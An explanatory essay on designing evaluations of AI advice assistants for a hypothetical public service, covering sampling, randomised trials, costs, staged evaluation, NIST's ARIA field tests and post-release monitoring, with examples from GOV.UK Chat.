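Suppose a national advice service answers the public's questions about tax, benefits and housing. Two suppliers have each offered an AI assistant to replace the search box on its website. The service, the assistants (A and B) and all their figures are invented, but the British government has faced a similar decision. It built GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that uses the government's published guidance to answer questions. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two public pilots. The Government Digital Service (2026) released it in the GOV.UK app in May 2026.

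### The decision and the questions

The managers start by writing down the decision they face, which is whether the website should offer assistant A, assistant B or the existing search box for the coming year. They also agree in advance what they will do if the results are mixed. Mukundan and colleagues propose a document for this purpose, the *Validity Case*, in which an institution states the claim it relies on, the evidence for that claim, the uses the evidence supports and what will happen if the evidence fails. The advice service could plan for a narrower use, such as switching an assistant off for housing questions if it does badly only on those.

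The relevant population is every question that visitors will ask the assistant next year. The service can approximate it by collecting questions in a pilot of a few weeks. Notes from phone calls and emails are a cheaper source, though people may explain more to an adviser than to a machine. The sample should include questions the assistant can't answer. Some people in the GOV.UK Chat pilots, for example, wanted an adviser who could see their personal records, which the assistant does not offer. The assistant should refer them to someone who can help, and a test without such questions would not show whether it does so or makes something up.

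The service draws 2,000 questions from the pilot. Suppose 5% of real questions are urgent, for example about an eviction deadline. The service includes 500 of these, instead of the 100 or so that a plain random sample would contain, then reweights the results. At an error rate of 8%, this cuts the margin of error for urgent questions from 5.3 percentage points to 2.4.

Experts then write the reference answers and date them. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) quotes a British government post about a Google AI overview that put the cost of setting up a charity at £40 by post or £13 online. Incorporating a company has cost £124 by post or £100 online since 1 February 2026, so an answer key written in January would have been out of date within weeks.

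### The product and the comparison

The service tests each assistant on its own website, with the hidden instructions, search tool and safety filters that visitors will get. Much of GOV.UK Chat, for example, lies outside the language model. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a router that decides how to handle each message, a search through official guidance, and two safety filters, one before the model answers and one after. A score for the model alone would cover none of these. Speed is also part of the product. GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and users were more satisfied when the testers simulated faster replies. Grading saved replies would not reveal that a visitor had given up waiting.

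Testing the bare models is enough to reduce a long list of suppliers to two. For the final choice, the contract should fix the model's version during the test and require notice of later changes.

A fair evaluation compares the assistants with the search box, which visitors will use if the service buys neither assistant. The website randomly assigns each visitor to the search box or one of the assistants, and returning visitors keep the version they had. The published list of methods for the GOV.UK Chat pilots includes no randomised comparison of this kind. The pilots show that people could use the assistant and often liked it, but not whether it left them better informed than ordinary search would have.

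### What to count

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest. The other 10% of answers were not all false, because assessors rated an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published government content, and those that failed often covered only part of the question. The assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% refers to those it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer, 9% got an inaccurate or incomplete one and 12% got none. The advice service should count false statements and omissions separately, because a person may look for the rest of an incomplete answer but has no reason to look further after a false one.

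The main outcome is the share of visitors who leave with a false belief about what they asked. As visitors finish, the website asks a random sample of them what they now think the answer is. An expert who doesn't know which version of the website each visitor used compares the responses with the guidance. Because the question comes at the end, it can't affect how people use the assistant.

Many visitors will ignore the invitation. The Government Digital Service analysed 576 surveys from a web pilot with 10,136 users (6%) and 45 from an app pilot with 641 users (7%). It reports that 73% of app users found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages match 33 and 29 people out of 45, so their margins of error are probably about 13 points. The advice service offers £5 for a response, which makes the visit a little less ordinary but should produce a more representative group.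 It also compares response rates, because the respondents might no longer be comparable if, for example, 60% of assistant users responded but only 40% of search users did.

A cheaper option is to pay participants to work through written cases with known answers, as Bean and colleagues did in their medical study. Experts then have to determine the correct answers to a few dozen questions instead of thousands. The results are less certain to apply to visitors, who have their own problems and more reason to read carefully.

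### How many replies and how many people

The service first tests the replies alone, because that costs less than testing people. Both assistants answer the same 2,000 questions. Suppose A gets 10% wrong and B gets 8% wrong, including 4% that both get wrong. The margin of error on the two-point difference is about 1.5 points, so B is probably better. If each assistant had answered a different set of 2,000 questions, the margin would have been about 2 points, too wide for the service to be confident of the difference.

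If an expert costs £40 an hour and takes ten minutes to check a reply, checking all 4,000 replies costs about £27,000. Alternatively, a language model could grade every reply while experts check 1,200 of them, including some that the model passed. That costs about £8,000 in expert time, but the model's grading errors add to the uncertainty.

B then goes into the user trial against the search box. The number of respondents needed in each group is

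*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares with a false belief. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 12% of search users and 9% of B's users hold a false belief, each group needs about 1,640 respondents. With £5 for the respondent and ten minutes of an expert's time, the two groups cost about £38,000. Including A as well would have added £19,000.

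*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the sample size to about 2,770 per group. The stricter level is sensible for a finding that others will rely on for years. But the advice service can cancel its contract after twelve months, so the usual level is probably enough.

The service uses an intention-to-treat analysis, so respondents who ignored the assistant and phoned instead still count in the assistant group. Some beliefs cannot be checked because the answer depends on facts the visitor did not give, so the service reports the result twice, counting these beliefs once as true and once as false.

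### Finding the cause of a bad result

If B does badly, the supplier can't learn from the user trial alone what to fix. The service therefore adds a small explanatory test in which B answers 500 of the original questions twice more, once without search and once with the correct page of guidance supplied. Visitors don't receive these replies, so the test doesn't make the service worse for anyone. Grading the replies costs about £7,000.

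Suppose B is wrong on 20% of questions without search, 8% with its normal search and 3% with the correct page. The errors in the normal product then divide into two parts:

errors with normal search (8%) = errors with the correct page (3%) + errors from failing to find it (5%)

The supplier should work on the search first. If B had still answered 7% of questions wrongly when given the correct page, better search would have made almost no difference, and the cause would be the model or unclear guidance. The Government Digital Service likewise tests GOV.UK Chat's components separately as well as together.

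The user trial can also help explain false beliefs if experts grade the reply as well as the visitor's belief. Suppose the 9% of B's users with a false belief consist of 5% who received a false reply and 4% who misunderstood a correct one. Even a model that made no mistakes might leave those 4% misinformed. Putting the main answer first, or asking the visitor to confirm a key fact, could help them more than a better model would.

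### Checks after release

Results can get worse after a successful pilot. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports on a tool that summarises asylum cases for Britain's Home Office. Spot checks found higher error rates than the pilot had, and experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. That share could still be enough to estimate the error rate, because precision depends on the number of summaries checked, not their share of the total, but spot checks don't help people whose summaries weren't checked.

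The advice service checks 300 randomly chosen replies a month, at a cost of £2,000. At an error rate of 8%, it expects 24 errors, and it investigates if it finds 34 or more. If the rate rises to 12%, this rule has about a two-in-three chance of catching the rise in the first month and a nine-in-ten chance within two months. If the rate stays at 8%, the rule gives a false alarm in about one month out of 40.

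A monthly sample is too slow to catch sudden changes. The American government launched a public chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. At first it contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including the claim to have won the 2020 election. Within about two days it had stopped answering certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Asking a chatbot the same hundred questions every day would reveal such a change almost at once. It would also show that the product had changed, whereas a shift in real conversations might only mean people were asking about other things.

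### BenchmarkCards and staged evaluation

Researchers have proposed several ways to make such evaluations routine. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* proposes a form called a BenchmarkCard. A benchmark's designers fill it in once, and anyone who thinks of relying on the benchmark then notes which of its assumptions hold in their own setting. Raman and colleagues completed one for the test questions in Bean and colleagues' medical study. Here is a shortened version:

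| Question on the card | Designers' answer | Does it hold in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Who created the examples? | Seven experienced physicians | No: patients write their own questions |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Partly: patients may omit or misreport facts |
| One message or several? | One | No: patients have a conversation |
| Does the model make the final decision? | Yes | No: the user does |
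| What does the benchmark measure? | How often the model picks the right diagnosis or treatment | No: the real result also depends on what the user does |

The card is quick to complete, and a buyer could use it to rule out an unsuitable benchmark in minutes. But this example has no questions about which tools the model has, how abstentions are treated or when the reference answers were written. The advice service would need to add all three, since each can change which assistant scores best.

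Raman and colleagues combine the cards with *staged evaluation*, which has five steps. Evaluators compare the card with the intended use, collect data on the assumptions that conversations can test, and then test those assumptions. Next, they rank the assumptions about human decisions and outcomes, and test the most important ones with behavioural studies or randomised trials. The advice service's design follows this order, with replies graded before visitors are recruited. Dropping A before the expensive stage saves money.

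Raman and colleagues answer the objection that this costs too much by saying that the early tests need only a few samples from real use. A few samples can reveal a very large problem but can't rule out a serious one. In the medical study, replacing doctors' messages with patients' lowered the models' score from 95% to 83%. A test with 50 messages of each kind would miss a drop of that size about half the time. Evaluators should therefore report the largest drop consistent with their sample, and not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that an assumption holds.

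Raman and colleagues have analysed only one trial in this way, after it finished. They describe the cards as "proposed but not validated", and no one yet knows whether buyers would make better decisions with them.

### Measuring what users can do

Mondal and Bhardwaj go further and argue that evaluators should measure *utility*, the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal:

utility = capability after using the assistant − capability before

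The SCU-GenEval framework (SCU stands for Stakeholder-Centered Utility) has four stages. Evaluators list the people affected and their goals, choose measures of the abilities those goals require, predict how the assistant might change behaviour, and then measure the change over time for each group. The baseline can be a person's ability before they first used the assistant, or their ability without help at the time of the later measurement.

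For the advice service, the choice of reference point could reverse the result. Suppose 85% of tenants can state the correct deadline for challenging a rent increase while they have the assistant open, compared with 70% of those using the search box. A month later, 60% of the first group and 65% of the second still know it without help. Compared with the search box, the assistant has improved immediate answers by 15 percentage points but lowered later recall by 5. This benefits a tenant who only needs to fill in a form today, but may not benefit one who will have to argue with a landlord next month.

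Simple before-and-after measurements can mislead because people also learn from letters, friends and the news, so the advice service would need to ask its randomly assigned search group the same question. The follow-up would be expensive, but the service could reduce the cost by sending it to a random quarter of respondents.

Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate their framework with a hypothetical company that is considering giving a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The supplier advertises a benchmark score of 89% and a 32% gain in speed. The full evaluation finds a benefit for senior engineers (+0.4) but harm for junior engineers (−0.3) and security review (−0.5). All the numbers are invented, so the example shows what a report from the framework would look like but is not evidence that coding assistants have these effects.

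To reduce costs, Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest a preregistered data-collection plan, simulated users, and cheap substitute measures for particular groups. They accept that a simulator could share the blind spots of the system under test, so evaluators must first check it against data from real use. The same applies to the substitute measures. Because these checks require data from real use, the savings begin only with the second evaluation.

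### NIST's field tests

The best-documented official programme of field tests is ARIA, run by the American standards agency NIST. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three levels of testing. Model testing uses preset prompts, red teaming uses deliberate attacks, and field testing has people use the application for realistic purposes. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The tasks were to discuss a TV series without spoilers, plan a meal and plan a trip.

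Field testers asked about a TV series, diet or trip of their own choosing and kept going until they had what they needed. They then rated the application and said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Seven trained annotators labelled 508 conversations from the pilot. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid or reliable.

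| Application | Preset prompts | Deliberate attacks | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, since they did different tasks. Compared with the field test, preset prompts made the trip planner and TV application look safer and the meal planner look much riskier. The field scores include users' opinions, but the differences remain on the five items that annotators scored in both tests. On those items, the trip planner averaged 0.7 with preset prompts and 2.1 in the field test, the TV application 2.3 and 2.9, and the meal planner 6.3 and 2.8. A few unusual requests could account for the meal planner's high score, though, since it had only eight preset prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better".

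The pilot also illustrates why users' opinions are a poor measure of truthfulness. In the same field test, users of the TV application gave it a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers, while annotators gave it 3.26 for breaking its rules. The annotators' score also covers withholding harmless information, so it does not prove that there were spoilers. But someone who has not seen a series may not recognise a spoiler, just as someone who asks about a deadline may not recognise a wrong date. In 15% of their initial judgements (111 of 741), even the annotators could not decide whether an application had broken a rule.

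NIST combines the results in a *measurement tree*, in which each score summarises the ones below it. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes the path from raw data to final score visible. In the three published examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three test scores. The meal planner's overall 6.30 therefore comes entirely from eight preset prompts, and the field test has no effect on it. Using the worst score is reasonable for a safety warning, but not for estimating how well the application performs in ordinary use. Greenberg and colleagues consider the trees better for describing systems than for comparing them until the uncertainty in the scores can be measured.

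NIST has continued to develop these methods. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), open for comment until October 2026, describes a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, offers similar help with field tests and red teaming, based on the CIRCLE framework. Organisations that want to run a field test now have plenty of guidance, but few published results to compare with their own.

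### The case for controlled benchmarks

A benchmark can compare twenty models in a day, which no buyer could do with a randomised trial. Every model gets the same questions, and anyone with the questions and settings can repeat the test. The advice service would also rely on controlled tests, using published scores to choose its two candidates, fixed questions to find out whether search or the model was at fault, and a daily set of questions to detect changes in the product.

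Controlled tests are also the only responsible way to study some dangers. A tester can ask an assistant about an overdose without waiting for a person at risk to ask. Attacks also need controlled tests. Across both GOV.UK Chat pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the assistant into an inappropriate or harmful response, and all failed. By the rule for error-free samples, the success rate of such attempts could still be as high as 0.6%, and casual users may not try what a determined attacker would. The Government Digital Service therefore also had specialists, including staff from the UK AI Security Institute, attack the system.

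Speed may be the strongest argument for benchmarks. Benchmark results for a new model can be ready on the day of its release. In contrast, the British Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) evaluates an AI trial that ran from December 2024 to March 2025. The department published it on 28 September 2026, a year and a half after the trial ended. NIST is also working on benchmark testing, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* describes its advice on making benchmark statistics more reliable.

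Critics of benchmarks accept much of this. Mondal and Bhardwaj value benchmarks for rapid development and for tracking capabilities when little is at stake, but they object to treating a score as sufficient evidence when mistakes have serious consequences. They also welcome harder benchmarks that models cannot have seen in training, but point out that a benchmark, however hard, would not show what users remember a month later. Raman and colleagues think benchmarks suit some fields better than others. Coding benchmarks come close to real use because a tester can run a program in a closed environment and see whether it works. Advice is harder to test this way because its effect depends on what a person does with it.

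*Reality Check* (2025) argues that developers can hardly train a model on a field test in advance when thousands of testers write their own prompts. Defenders of benchmarks should accept that field tests have this advantage.

### Cost, privacy, access and ageing results

The advice service's plan costs about £96,000 in its first year: £27,000 to grade the replies, £38,000 for the user trial, £7,000 for the explanatory test and £24,000 for monthly checks. This excludes the pilot and the staff who organise the work. Mondal and Bhardwaj answer objections about cost by comparing the cost of an evaluation with the harm it prevents. If the service has a million visitors a year and the evaluation prevents a choice that would mislead an extra 3% of them, the service spends about £3 per person protected. A charity with 10,000 visitors would spend £320 per person on the same plan. It would do better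 to share a question set with similar charities and limit its own work to a small sample of replies.

Privacy is a problem even for a careful organisation, because people put personal details into their questions. One reader left such details in a public comment below the Government Digital Service's account of its pilots, and staff had to remove them. The advice service should strip out names and account numbers before experts see the conversations, keep the text in-house and publish only totals. Removing too much is also a problem, because an expert may need to know someone's age or income to judge whether the reply was right.

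Companies that run popular assistants have far more usage data than their customers or outside researchers. An organisation that buys an assistant can narrow the gap by writing access to its own users' conversations into the contract. For researchers, Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a shared repository with public descriptions of each deployment and controlled access to the outcomes, and Raman and colleagues propose a database of trials and tested assumptions. Under either proposal, companies would still have little incentive to contribute bad results.

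The next update may change B's 8% error rate, but the questions people ask and the ways they misread a reply probably change more slowly. If the supplier replaces the model, the service can rerun its 2,000 questions to forecast the new model's errors before release, much as OpenAI does by replaying conversations. The service needs a new user trial only if the replies take a very different form or the assistant starts to do more than answer questions. The reference answers go out of date when laws or fees change.

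The table lists the main choices in the advice service's design, using the invented costs above.

| Design choice | What it adds | What it costs | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from a pilot | The real mix and wording, including questions with no answer | Several weeks, plus removal of personal details | Notes from phone calls and emails |
| Extra urgent questions | A margin of 2.4 points instead of 5.3 on their error rate | A slightly wider margin on the average | A separate set of written urgent cases |
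| The full product | The effects of search, filters and delays | Access to each supplier's system and a fixed version | The bare model, for a first shortlist |
| Experts grade every reply | Error rates that do not depend on an automatic grader | £27,000 | An automatic grader and 1,200 expert checks, £8,000 |
| Randomised user trial | What visitors believe, compared with the search box | £38,000 | Paid volunteers with written cases |
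| Tests without search and with the correct page | The part of the product that needs fixing | £7,000 | 200 questions instead of 500, £2,700 |
| Follow-up after a month | What people can do without the assistant | A second payment, and many people who do not reply | A random quarter of respondents |
| 300 replies checked each month | Warning of a gradual rise in errors | £24,000 a year | Fewer replies, with a slower warning |
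| Fixed questions asked daily | The date of any sudden change in the product | Little, apart from keeping the answers up to date | A weekly run |
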